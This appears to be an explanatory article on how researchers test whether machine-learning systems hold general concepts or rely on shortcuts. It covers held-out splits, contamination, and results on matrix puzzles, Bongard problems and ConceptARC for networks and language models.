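# Testing whether a machine-learning system has a concept or only solves instances

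## Three levels of generalisation and why a held-out test set does not separate them

Evaluations of conceptual generalisation test whether a machine-learning system has a general idea or can only solve particular problems that involve it. This is difficult because both kinds of system can give the same right answers. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, point out that people tend to assume that a system which recognises one instance of a concept will understand the others, as a person would. Researchers have tried to test that assumption by changing the problems in controlled ways and recording where the system stops answering correctly.

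Take a small puzzle on a grid of coloured cells. A blue rectangular outline stands in the middle of the grid, with one grey dot within it and a second grey dot far away in a corner. A few solved examples with the same layout have shown that one of the dots should turn red. The system turns the dot within the outline red, which is correct. At least four rules give that answer:

- recolour the dot that the outline encloses;
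- recolour the dot nearest to the middle of the grid;
- recolour the dot nearest to a blue cell;
- recolour the dot that has blue cells both to its left and to its right in the same row.

Only the first rule uses the concept "inside". A concept is a general idea that applies to indefinitely many cases, including unfamiliar ones. The grid is an instance, one concrete problem that calls for the concept. A task is a set of instances that the same rule solves, here "recolour the enclosed dot". The other three are shortcuts, rules that give right answers on the test items without using the intended concept.

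Networks do learn such rules. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned to classify by position. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely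 from that hospital's rate of the disease.

### The three levels

A variant test (level 1) keeps the rule of the task and changes numbers, names, wording, colours or positions. In the puzzle, the outline might become green, the rectangle might move to a corner and the stray dot might move to the middle. The last two changes would expose a system that relies on the rule about the middle of the grid. They would not expose one that relies on the rule about left and right, because a dot inside a closed outline always has outline cells on both sides. A variant test rules out only the shortcuts that its author thought of. To catch the left-and-right shortcut, the tester needs a foil, an item that looks like a case of the concept but is not one. An example is a dot between the arms of a U-shaped line, which has line cells on both sides but is not enclosed.

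In a concept-level test (level 2), the rule changes, but solving the new task needs the same concept in the same kind of material. On the same grids, the system might now have to erase everything outside the outline or count the dots inside it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which presents a large set of grid puzzles, similarly distinguishes abstraction within a task, which means finding the rule that a few examples share, from abstraction across tasks, as when several puzzles have different rules but all depend on whether something lies inside or outside a region.

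A cross-domain test (level 3) tests the same concept in different subject matter, notation or sensory form. For "inside", the tester could print the letters a b (c d) e and ask which are inside the brackets. Or the tester could tell a short story in which someone puts a coin in a cup and the cup in a drawer, then ask whether the coin is in the drawer. Habits about cells and colours don't help with either question. The new material also requires other skills, such as reading prose, so a system may fail at this level even if it has the concept.

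The boundaries between the levels are a matter of judgement. In a well-known family of puzzles, the solver sees a b c change to a b d and has to change i j k in the same way. Suppose the tester supplies a rearranged alphabet. The rule is still "replace the last letter with its successor", which makes the puzzle a variant. But the solver now has to find successors in an order it has never met, so one could as reasonably call the rearranged alphabet a new domain. The research literature does not settle such cases. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on language processing and found no precise definition of a domain. They also note that "task" can mean anything from a traditional language problem to one small part of it. When reporting such a test, it is better to state what changed and what stayed the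 same than to rely on the level's number.

### What a held-out score predicts

In the standard machine-learning evaluation, researchers split a collection of examples at random, train the system on one part and test it on the other. The second part, called the held-out test set, comes from the same source as the training examples. This test exposes a system that has only memorised its training data. It cannot separate the three levels, because a random split of one task contains no new tasks or domains, and it contains variants only as far as the source varies.

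A line of mathematics shows how little a held-out score says about shortcuts. Let P be the probability distribution that produces both the training and the test examples, and let acc(f) be the probability that a rule f answers correctly on an input from P. Held-out accuracy is an estimate of acc(f). Now compare the intended rule f with a shortcut g. They can earn different marks only where their answers differ, so

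|acc(f) − acc(g)| ≤ P(f and g give different answers).

If every enclosed dot in the source is also the dot nearest to the middle, the right-hand side is zero, and no test set from that source, however large, can distinguish the two rules. If the rules disagree on one input in a hundred, a perfect system and one that uses the shortcut score within one percentage point of each other. On a different source, where the rules disagree half the time, the same two systems could score fifty percentage points apart.

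D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the held-out check as guaranteeing only average performance on future data from P. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, the behaviour the user gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already measured such differences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences. They were then tested on sentence pairs with subject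 and object swapped, where, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on items of this type used syntax, while the others used something close to a bag-of-words strategy, which ignores word order.

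The better and worse rules that BERT could learn scored equally well on the held-out data, so which one it learned depended on chance. Sometimes the shortcut scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so the rule with the highest held-out score has to use them, and retraining the model with another seed would not help.

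Results on shifted data do not always vary this widely between runs. *WILDS* (2020) covers a range of datasets in which training and test data differ as they do in practice. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on the shifted data and 2.0 points on ordinary held-out data. *WILDS* suggests that the spread may be small because each dataset offers several training sources and a shifted validation set for choosing between models. Using varied sources seems to be a remedy for wide spreads, since it makes the rules more likely to give different predictions.

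A held-out score can fail to predict accuracy even on new items collected in the same way. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, ran twelve image classifiers on 10,000 new pictures that other researchers had gathered by the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The classifiers' accuracy was 11.8 to 13.6 percentage points lower than on the validation pictures, which developers had long had access to. Rohlfs attributes the gap to overfitting to those validation pictures, though small differences in the new set could explain some of it. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so the old scores still showed which model was better. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, explain that the main results of learning theory assume test data that resemble the training data, and that there is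 no guarantee in the general case where they differ.

### Contamination

Large language models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may already contain the test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Developers filter out verbatim copies, but this can miss copies that keep the logic of a test item and change all of its wording.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such disguised copies. They found at least one copy of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of about 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies. In a second experiment, they trained Olmo 3 on disguised copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning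 problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half, of which the model had seen no copies, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed near 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when a gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not beyond it.

It is less certain that the gain stops at the benchmark. The 28% score on the detective puzzles is close to guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. Copies of MBPP problems also raised the score on a second programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%. The evidence for the inflation itself is stronger. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that real training data contains about four copies per test item in every 10,000 examples. Even with copies at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than cleanly trained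 counterparts.

### Two demands on a concept-holder

Barsalou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, sets out a view on which a concept is a "competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category", whereas many psychological theories treat it as a fixed definition or a typical example. On Barsalou's view, having the concept of pizza means being able to represent endlessly many pizzas as occasions require. Tests at the three levels can only sample this ability, and the further apart the samples lie, the better they support the claim that a system has the concept.

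The other answer concerns what happens inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that concepts must act as causes in thinking, apply to things in the world, combine into larger thoughts, be learnable in many cases, and be the same for different people. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned most of this into four tests for image networks, using artificial pictures whose categories each combine a layout, a shape and a type of edge:

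- the right visual features must determine the label (grounded);
- a single detector must find "vertical" in the network's internal state whatever shape accompanies it (token of a type);
- deleting one component from that state must leave the others intact (modular);
- deleting a component must also stop the network from making the distinctions that depend on it (causal).

The networks largely passed the first three tests, and all failed the fourth. After "layout" was deleted, for instance, they could still tell apart categories that differed only in layout. The deletion method may be at fault, because it removes only the simplest form of the information. Lovering and Pavlick regard their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Variant, concept-level and cross-domain tests record only answers, so they do not test the causal requirement.

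### Other ways of dividing generalisation

The three levels overlap with older schemes. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes local generalisation (new cases of a known task), broad generalisation (a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee) and extreme generalisation (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones). Chollet grades whole systems by the range of tasks they can handle, whereas the three levels describe how far a system can apply a single concept. The GenBench taxonomy, from a review by Hupkes and colleagues, sorts experiments along five axes. One axis lists six types of generalisation: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, and robustness to flawed data collection. Level 2 is closest to the "task" type and level 3 to the "domain" type, but a GenBench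 domain is a body of text with its own topic or style, so moving between domains is a much smaller step than moving from grids to stories.

### The case for measuring performance alone

Some researchers doubt that the question is worth asking. Many systems will only meet the inputs their developers expect, and for those systems held-out accuracy is what the user needs to know. Chollet, who argues against judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks, grants that such skill is a "perfectly appropriate" measure when the task as specified is the whole aim. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) go further in *On the Measure of a Model*, though they are discussing the word "intelligence". They argue that attributing a model's successes to some hidden property adds nothing to the observable record of those successes, and that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably the model performs.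 The same argument applies to "has the concept". Spiesberger and colleagues raise a practical objection to their own work, which is that shallow generalisation may do no harm if developers can bring every common task into the training data.

Much of this is right, and a tester can accept it and still keep the three levels. Scores at levels 2 and 3 measure performance over a broader range of tasks, which is close to what Dhar and colleagues want. Saying that a system has a concept then means predicting that it will keep answering correctly on inputs nobody has listed. That prediction matters only when the inputs can change, as they did when the pneumonia classifier was given scans from a new hospital.

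## Matrix puzzles and Bongard problems with attributes held out of training

To test how a network performs when its inputs change, researchers need to know exactly what was in its training data. Puzzles modelled on human intelligence tests make this possible because researchers can generate them in large numbers with a program and keep chosen features out of the training set.

Matrix puzzles are usually modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven introduced in the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three grid with the bottom-right cell empty and chooses the missing drawing from eight candidates, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Suppose the first row shows a triangle, a square and a pentagon, the second shows a square, a pentagon and a hexagon, and the third begins with a pentagon and a hexagon. The number of sides grows by one along each row, so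 the missing drawing is a heptagon.

### How programs generate the puzzles

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), which has 1.2 million training puzzles. For each puzzle, a program picks one to four triples, each consisting of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. There are five relations: progression, the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, and "consistent union", in which the three cells draw on a common set of values in any order. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour (a shade of grey), position and number. The triple (progression, shape, number) makes the number of shapes increase along the rows or columns. The triple (XOR, shape, position) puts a shape in the third cell wherever exactly one of the first two cells has one. Some triples make no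 sense, such as a progression in line type, and excluding them leaves 29. The program then chooses particular values, may vary the other attributes at random as a distraction, and draws the picture.

RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles released in 2019, is built in a similar way. According to *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), it uses five attributes (number, position, type, size and colour) and applies one of four rules to each, always along the rows. The figures come in seven layouts, from a single figure in the centre of each cell to a grid with nine places.

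A tester can separate a concept, such as progression, from the attribute it applies to by training a network on matrix puzzles with progressions in number and size, then testing it on puzzles with progressions in shade.

### Eight splits of PGM

Barrett and colleagues split PGM into training and test puzzles in eight ways and trained their best network, the Wild Relation Network, from scratch for each split. This network compares the cells in pairs and scores each candidate answer separately. The table gives the network's accuracy on new puzzles of the kind it trained on, its accuracy on the test puzzles, and the test accuracy of another network that received only the eight answer choices.

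| Split | What is new in the test puzzles | Training kind | Test | Choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | Sizes or shades that lie between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Two familiar triples together for the first time | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Rules on two attributes together for the first time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
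| Held-out triples | A relation on an object and attribute it never governed in training | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Extrapolation | Sizes or shades from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Held-out line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

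The network could partly recombine triples from its training. It did no better than the network given only the answer choices when a rule applied to an attribute that had no rules in training. Those attributes are not too hard in themselves, since the same network solved 58.9% of single-rule puzzles about colour and 61.0% of those about type after training on all triples. The failure could reflect a missing concept, or the network may have learned to ignore variation in the colour of shapes because it never affected the answer in the training puzzles.

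Interpolation and extrapolation are variant tests, since the rule stays the same and only the values change. The held-out triples and attributes are closer to concept-level tests. But the network scored lower on extrapolation than on either kind of new pairing. Barrett and colleagues suspect it could not perceive values outside its training range. They also warn against comparing absolute scores between splits, because the test sets may differ in difficulty. In the neutral split, for example, the network solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes and 26.4% of those about their size.

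In a second round, the network also had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each training puzzle. Its accuracy rose from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs, and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out pairs of triples. It reached only 13.0% on rules about the colour of shapes. Practice in naming the parts helped the network recombine them but did not help it apply a relation to a new attribute.

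Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, but might not know what XOR means for sizes. They did not measure this, and they considered a human baseline misleading because people come to the test without training. In informal trials, experienced solvers could score above 80%, while newcomers often could not answer every question.

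### Bongard-LOGO

The Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised a different kind of puzzle in the 1960s. The solver looks at six drawings that obey a rule and six that break it, and must state the rule. Bongard made only a hundred of these, too few to train a network, so *BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) generated 12,000 new ones with short drawing programs. In the new puzzles, the solver sorts further drawings into one group or the other instead of stating the rule, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

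The study tested eight kinds of network on four new test sets. Twelve people also attempted 20 problems from each set. Six of them studied the instructions carefully ("experts") and six skimmed or ignored them ("amateurs"). The human results for the two abstract sets are pooled.

| Test set | What is new | Best network | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form shapes | Shapes with one more stroke than any in training | 66.3% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
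| Basic shapes | New pairs of shapes, such as a fan with a trapezoid | 73.3% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Abstract, combined | New pairs of familiar attributes, such as "convex" and "symmetric" | 63.9% | 90.7% | 71.0% |
| Abstract, novel | An attribute absent from training: "has eight straight lines" | 65.4% | 90.7% | 71.0% |

Unlike in PGM, the networks did not fall to chance on the held-out attribute, and they did no worse on it than on new pairs of old attributes. One likely reason is that the training set contained rules about other numbers of straight lines, so a rule about eight was only slightly different. An attribute held out of training can therefore be very similar to the training data or very different from it. A version of the Wild Relation Network did worst here, scoring 78.7% in training and 50.1% to 54.3% on the four test sets.

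The human scores also depend on preparation. On the abstract problems, people who read the instructions carefully scored about 20 points higher than the amateurs, who were only six or seven points ahead of the best network.

### The leak in RAVEN's answer choices

RAVEN's generator made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the correct drawing. The correct drawing therefore had the most common value of every attribute among the choices, so a solver could find it without looking at the matrix. For example, if six of the eight choices are pentagons, five are black and six are the same size, the answer is the black pentagon of that size.

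Hu and colleagues tested this by training two existing networks on the choices alone. CoPINet scored 94.2%, compared with 91.4% on the whole puzzle, and ResNet scored 71.9%, compared with 53.4%. Hu and colleagues then built a repaired set, I-RAVEN. They picked three attributes of the correct drawing, chose one alternative value for each, and used all eight combinations of original and alternative values as the choices. Each value occurs in exactly four choices, so a majority vote no longer identifies the answer. On I-RAVEN, the choices-only networks scored 14.2% and 12.2%, which is about chance. With the whole puzzle, CoPINet scored 46.1%, about half its score on the original set.

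The average person solves a little over 80% of RAVEN puzzles. Other specialised networks later beat that score on the repaired versions as well. The leak cannot explain their scores, but the held-out puzzles still came from the same generator as the training puzzles.

### Sameness and Progression in new forms

Odouard and Mitchell tested whether two such networks, MRNet and SCL, had the concepts that the puzzles are about. Both networks score every choice separately, so they could not exploit the leak by comparing choices. After training on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles in five of the seven layouts, MRNet solved 73% of 10,000 test puzzles and SCL solved 89%. Odouard and Mitchell then made 210 new puzzles by hand for Sameness, in which something stays constant, and 80 for Progression, in which something grows or shrinks. MRNet solved 49% of the Sameness puzzles and 44% of the Progression puzzles. SCL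 solved 62% and 68%.

Eight sample puzzles illustrate the failures. Both networks succeeded when every attribute, or only the colour, stayed constant along a row, but failed when the number and shape of the objects stayed constant. They also failed when the inner figure in each cell had the same shape as the figure around it. RAVEN's own rules all apply along rows, so training had never required that comparison. In the Progression samples, both networks succeeded when the number of sides of a single figure increased and when the size of an outer figure increased. When the number of sides increased for several objects in different positions, MRNet failed and SCL succeeded. Both failed when the number of objects increased.

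Odouard and Mitchell conclude that the networks' grasp of the two concepts is lacking. The drops of 21 to 29 points are too large to be sampling error, which is roughly 7 to 11 points either way for sets of this size. That estimate is imperfect because puzzles that share a design are not fully independent. The networks still scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they had learned something that carried over.

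The new puzzles may also have been more difficult, which is harder to rule out. Odouard and Mitchell believed that people would find them relatively easy, but had not yet tested anyone. Layout alone can change accuracy a great deal. Hu and colleagues' network solved 78.2% of I-RAVEN puzzles with one central figure and 42.4% of those with a nine-place grid. If the handmade puzzles were more crowded than the test set, accuracy would have dropped even in a network with a sound concept of sameness. To tell whether a network lacks the concept or the puzzles are just harder, a tester needs equally crowded puzzles with familiar rules. A later section covers this method and others.

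In a small pilot, Odouard and Mitchell did the same with ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. They took the program that had come second in a public ARC competition and chose two concepts from puzzles it had solved. One solved puzzle required identifying the colour of the topmost stripe. Variations on its concept, "top and bottom", included identifying the topmost object and putting an object below a stripe. Another solved puzzle required moving all objects to a red boundary, and one variation required moving them to the nearest outer vertical boundary.

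With three guesses per puzzle, the program solved four of 14 top/bottom variations (29%) and one of 12 boundary variations (8%), compared with 19% of the puzzles in the competition's hidden test. A program with a 19% chance of solving each puzzle would solve four or more of 14 about 27% of the time, and at most one of 12 about 30% of the time. The pilot therefore supports no reliable conclusion about either concept, and Odouard and Mitchell present it only as an illustration of the method.

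### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

All the networks discussed so far were small and were trained on only one type of puzzle. Current multimodal models, which take both text and images, attempt such puzzles without special training. Outsiders cannot check what data these models were trained on, so they can rarely say that an attribute was held out.

Language models have had uneven results on the older puzzles. In *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4.1-Mini scored 46.9% on 1,200 questions from RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version of RAVEN, and three other models scored between 30% and 35%. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested models on 99 of Bongard's original problems. GPT-4o solved 24 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44, or 51 when it also wrote small programs to check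 its candidate rules. Participants in an earlier study solved 47 on average, and the five best participants averaged about 63.

Bongard's problems have been in print for over fifty years, so the models may have memorized the solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues checked this by giving the models the rule, asking them to classify drawings, and then swapping the two groups. Accuracy hardly changed. The check is weak because a model given the rule does not need to recall it, so memorization could still have helped the models find rules.

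The same classification task gives evidence about perception. Even when given the correct rule and ten sorted drawings, Claude misclassified about one new drawing in six, and GPT-4o more than one in five. These errors cannot have come from difficulty finding the rule. Other failures seem to have a different cause. Models did well on problems about triangles and on problems about concavity, but Langenfeld and colleagues' system never proposed the rule "triangle on the concave side of the arc".

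Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure directly how much perception contributes to errors. They had GPT-4o describe each Bongard-LOGO drawing on its own, so that no comparison between drawings could enter the description, and then solve the problem with the descriptions added. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73%. They also read the model's reasoning on 100 problems. Without descriptions, it made 38 errors, 32 of which (84%) began with a misperceived drawing.

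That figure probably overstates how much better vision would help. Wang and colleagues classified each error by the earliest step that went wrong, so a problem that the model misperceived and would also have misreasoned counts as perceptual. When the model was given descriptions, perceptual errors fell from 32 to 13, but reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14. Total failures therefore fell from 38 to 27, or by 29%. Because the descriptions were imperfect, perfect perception would plausibly fix between 29% and 84% of the failures, for a model that is now old. *Perception or Reasoning* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the earliest error. It counts how many failures a model recovers when it gets better visual information but keeps its own reasoning, and how many when it gets better reasoning but keeps its own visual information.

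Another approach is to translate the puzzles into text. Such translations usually assume perfect perception, so *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a text-based successor to I-RAVEN, adds simulated uncertainty about what the figures are. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 140 RAVEN pictures and on 200 matrices made of letters, digits and symbols. The models did better on the text matrices than on the pictures, while people did much worse, scoring 43% on the text in multiple choice against about 81% on the pictures. The text matrices are different puzzles, so the gap in the models' scores does not measure perception alone. But the text matrices cannot simply have been easier, because people found them harder.

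*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026), a newer dataset of 108,797 generated Bongard-style problems, again controls what a network sees in training. It keeps 24 combinations of rules out of the training set but includes their component rules separately. GPT-6-Sol, which was not trained on the dataset, picked the right rule from a list in 68.8% of the problems with rules from the training set and 84.1% of those with held-out combinations. When it had to state the rule itself, it was right in 21.3% and 5.3%. When given the rule in words, it wrote programs whose scenes obeyed the rule about 85% and 83% of the time. Most of its difficulty was therefore in inferring the rule from the pictures, which takes both perception and reasoning.

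Xu and colleagues' results for the small models they trained show why it is useful to test on held-out combinations as well as familiar rules. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right rule in 42.3% of the problems with familiar rules and 62.5% of those with held-out combinations. Training raised the familiar score to 87.3% but slightly lowered the held-out score, to 58.7%. The untrained model had scored higher on the held-out problems, so their difficulty can't explain why the trained model did worse on them than on the familiar ones. Training improved both of UniLIP-3B's scores, from 64.1% to 85.0% on familiar rules and from 37.6% to 66.0% on held-out combinations. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the random seed may explain some of the difference between the two models.

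## ConceptARC: grid puzzles grouped by concept

Odouard and Mitchell's ARC pilot was too small to support conclusions about its two concepts. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, then used the same design for a larger test, with ten new puzzles for each of 16 concepts. If a system solves one puzzle about "inside", a tester can check whether it also solves the other nine.

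### The ARC format

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of 1,000 puzzles that François Chollet created in 2019. Each task begins with a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids showing an input and the output that the task's rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new grid, the test input, and must produce the output grid, including its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Programs and language models usually receive the grids as digits, so the row 2 1 0 1 is red, blue, black, blue.

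An answer is correct only if every cell is right. Random guessing almost never works, because even a 3×3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways. In matrix puzzles, one random guess in eight succeeds. But under this scoring, a solver who gets one cell wrong earns the same mark as one who has no idea of the rule.

Chollet wanted the tasks to require only what people know from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to compare small numbers and how simple shapes fit together. Moskvichev and colleagues saw two problems with using his collection to test concepts. Many of the tasks are hard even for people. The collection also does not test any one concept systematically, so a right answer to a single counting task may come from a shortcut.

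### Ten tasks for each concept

ConceptARC's tasks are simpler, and each one centres on a single concept. Half of the 16 concepts are properties or relations, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". The other half are operations, such as "copy", "count" and "move to boundary". Three of the tasks for Sameness work like this:

- The grid contains several objects, and the output keeps only those with the same shape.
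- The grid contains several lines, and the output keeps only those with the same orientation.
- A grey line divides the grid into two halves. If the halves are identical, the output contains both, and otherwise it contains only the left one.

These tasks share a concept, but solving them takes almost entirely different procedures. A program that compares two halves of a grid cell by cell would solve the last task but make no progress on the first.

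ConceptARC has 160 tasks with three test inputs each, or 480 test inputs in total. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which describes a program for solving such puzzles, counts them this way, but Beger and colleagues call each test input a task and count 480 tasks. The difference matters when comparing scores, because a system can solve most of the test inputs and still fail at least one in many of the 160 tasks.

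The test inputs of one ConceptARC task form a small variant test, and the ten tasks for a concept form a concept-level test. ConceptARC has no cross-domain test because every task uses coloured grids.

Moskvichev and colleagues concede that a few tasks are ambiguous and a few have shortcuts. In some, for example, the correct output is an exact copy of the test input. They argue that no shortcut is likely to work for most of the tasks in a group. This is reasonable for a group as varied as Sameness, but it depends on how varied each group is, and the researchers based the tasks on their own intuitions about each concept.

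### People and machines in 2023

Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online. They excluded 67 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations or failed at least two of the simplest tasks, so the human scores describe people who were trying. Participants saw the puzzles as pictures and had three guesses per test input. They averaged 91% correct over the 16 concepts, ranging from 83% for "order" to 97% for "clean up".

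GPT-4, which received the grids as text and also had three guesses, averaged 19%. It scored below 30% on every concept except "center", where it reached 33%. The winning program from a 2020 ARC competition averaged 51%, with scores from 23% on "copy" to 77% on "extend to boundary". It searched through combinations of 142 ready-made grid operations until it found a combination that reproduced the demonstrations. Nobody designed it to have concepts, so a fairly high score on one group is weak evidence that a solver has the concept unless we also know something about how the solver works.

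In a sample of wrong answers, many of the human errors were near misses. In one "copy" task, a participant correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but then deleted the original. The program's wrong answer to the same input showed no sign of copying. Exact marking gives both answers zero, so it understates the difference between them.

These machine results are now out of date. In 2025, Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same test inputs as text and allowed one guess. It scored 77.1%, while people working from pictures got 73.0% right on their first guess. When o3 also worked from pictures, it scored 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run small programs. These scores don't show whether o3's correct answers came from the intended concepts, but the rules it stated help to show this.

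### A generator for concept tasks

ConceptARC has two weaknesses as a test of current models. Ten tasks per concept is a small sample, and the tasks have been public since 2023, so they may be in a model's training data. In *BDH-CQ*, for example, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report training their small puzzle-solving model partly on ConceptARC.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in *ConceptARC at Scale* by writing a program that generates new tasks. It builds each task from three components:

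- a layout, which determines what the input grid contains and where;
- a selector, which picks out the objects or cells to change;
- an action, which determines what happens to them.

Suppose the layout is a hollow yellow rectangle surrounded by red cells. A selector that picks objects inside the rectangle, combined with an action that turns them green, makes a task about "inside and outside". If the selector picks objects above a reference object instead, the task is about "above and below". Each concept limits which components can be combined. Relations such as "inside" mainly limit the selector, while operations such as "count" mainly limit the action.

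Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a program could produce interesting and varied tasks for a concept unless it already understood the concept in a general way. The new generator does not refute this, because people wrote the components and limits for each concept, and the program recombines them. It can express all 160 of the original handmade tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues used the generator to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each concept, or 1,600 in all. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the tasks had an inconsistent rule or demonstrations that left the rule unclear, and the team corrected those tasks. A second reviewer then judged all but four tasks to be valid, and the team revised those four.

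They also checked whether the tasks express their intended concepts. An annotator who did not know the intended concept gave each task one of the 16 labels, or "other", and picked the intended label for 96.75% of them. Random choice would be right about 6% of the time. This shows that a person can recognise the concept in a task, but not that a solver needs the concept to find the answer. An annotator who sees hundreds of tasks from one generator may also start to recognise a concept by its usual layouts.

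The labels are also broader than they look. Under "inside and outside", one task recolours lines inside a container, and another removes coloured cells between two lines. The second task counts being between two lines as the concept, though a very close property, having blue cells on both sides, was only a shortcut in the two-dot puzzle. A solver could do well on one kind of task and badly on the other, and an average score would hide the difference.

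### Scores by concept

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model was run three times, with one guess per test input. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average, 63.48%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. The table shows Qwen's scores on both sets beside the 2023 results. People and GPT-4 had three guesses, so their scores are not strictly comparable with Qwen's.

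| Concept | People, original set | GPT-4, original set | Qwen3.5-27B, original set | Qwen3.5-27B, ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 90% | 23% | 93.3% | 73.4% |
| Center | 94% | 33% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Filled and not filled | 96% | 17% | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 91% | 27% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 10% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Same and different | 88% | 17% | 95.6% | 36.3% |
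| Top and bottom (height) | 95% | 23% | 94.4% | 66.2% |
| Top and bottom (overlap) | 93% | 20% | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Clean up | 97% | 20% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Complete shape | 85% | 23% | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 85.6% | 58.4% |
| Count | 88% | 13% | 91.1% | 33.3% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 7% | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 3% | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Move to boundary | 91% | 20% | 91.1% | 68.5% |
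| Order | 83% | 27% | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Average | 91% | 19% | 86.7% | 63.5% |

On ConceptARC-100, the three best models are all weakest on "count", "order" and "same and different". Tasks for these concepts often require the solver to compare several objects by height, shape or number, whereas many of the easier tasks depend on a position in the grid.

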